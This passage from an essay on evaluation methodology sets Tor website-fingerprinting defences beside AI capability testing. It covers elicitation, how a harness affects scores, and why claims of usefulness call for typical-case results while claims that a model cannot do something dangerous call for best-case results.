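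Defending against the best-equipped attacker would slow page loading and increase bandwidth use for all Tor users, including those whom no attacker is likely to identify. According to figures that Pulls and Dahlberg collected, a defence called Walkie-Talkie adds 31 per cent to bandwidth and 34 per cent to loading times, while Tamaraw, a stronger one, adds 103 and 140 per cent. The attacker's best case is a good reason to look for a defence, but Tor's developers also need to know the typical case to judge how many people a defence would help.

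### Elicitation

AI evaluators have the same problem with preparation. A language model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or clumsy tools. Trying to get the best performance out of a system is called elicitation.

The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI reports that a better harness raised GPT-4's score on a version of SWE-bench about tenfold, so anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

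A standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. But to compare two models at their best, a tester has to put equal work into each model's harness.

Jansen's rule that attackers may prepare however they like, as long as the test stays realistic, also makes sense for elicitation. A tester may give a model better tools, a longer memory or more attempts if somebody using the model could do the same. Removing the hard parts of the task, or supplying hints that nobody would have in practice, changes the test. As with a classifier's success on scripted visits, a high score obtained that way might not carry over to real use.

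### Claims of usefulness and claims about danger

Whether evaluators should report the typical or the best result depends on the claim. The typical result suits a claim that a product is useful, because the product's usual customers have ordinary skills and limited patience. But if the claim is that a model can't do something dangerous, evaluators should report the best result, because the claim has to hold for the most capable person likely to try.

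In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better when given complete written scenarios than members of the public did when using the same models. Correcting the models' scores down to the public's results is right for a claim about usefulness. A health service that wants to offer such a chatbot to the public should rely on the public's results, or better, run a new trial with a current model.

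Suppose a developer applies the same correction to a test of whether a model can help someone break into a company's network. With complete instructions from a security expert, the model gets into 60 per cent of the test networks. When members of the public use it, they succeed in 2 per cent of attempts. The 2 per cent figure may be an accurate average, but it would be a mistake to release the model because of it. Attackers are not a random sample of the public, and some of them can write instructions as good as the expert's. If one of them publishes instructions that work, less skilled people can copy them.

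Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 87 per cent for 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail on a well-defended network for the same reason every time, and repeated failures may alert the defenders. But an attacker who gets in once can ignore the 99 failures, whereas a patient who gets 99 bad answers and one good one has no way of knowing which to trust.

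Judging a system's usefulness by its best-case score leads to the opposite mistake. A company might buy a coding system because it solved 90 per cent of a set of tasks when experts tuned the harness and picked the best of many attempts. To get the same results, the company's own programmers would have to tune the harness and check every attempt, which could take longer than doing the work by hand.

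Best-case tests are also better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. A model has the ability to break into a realistic test network if it does so and the testers can repeat the result, but a failure shows only that they did not find a way to make it succeed. A developer who cites such a failure as evidence of safety should say who the testers were, what tools they gave the model and how long they tried.
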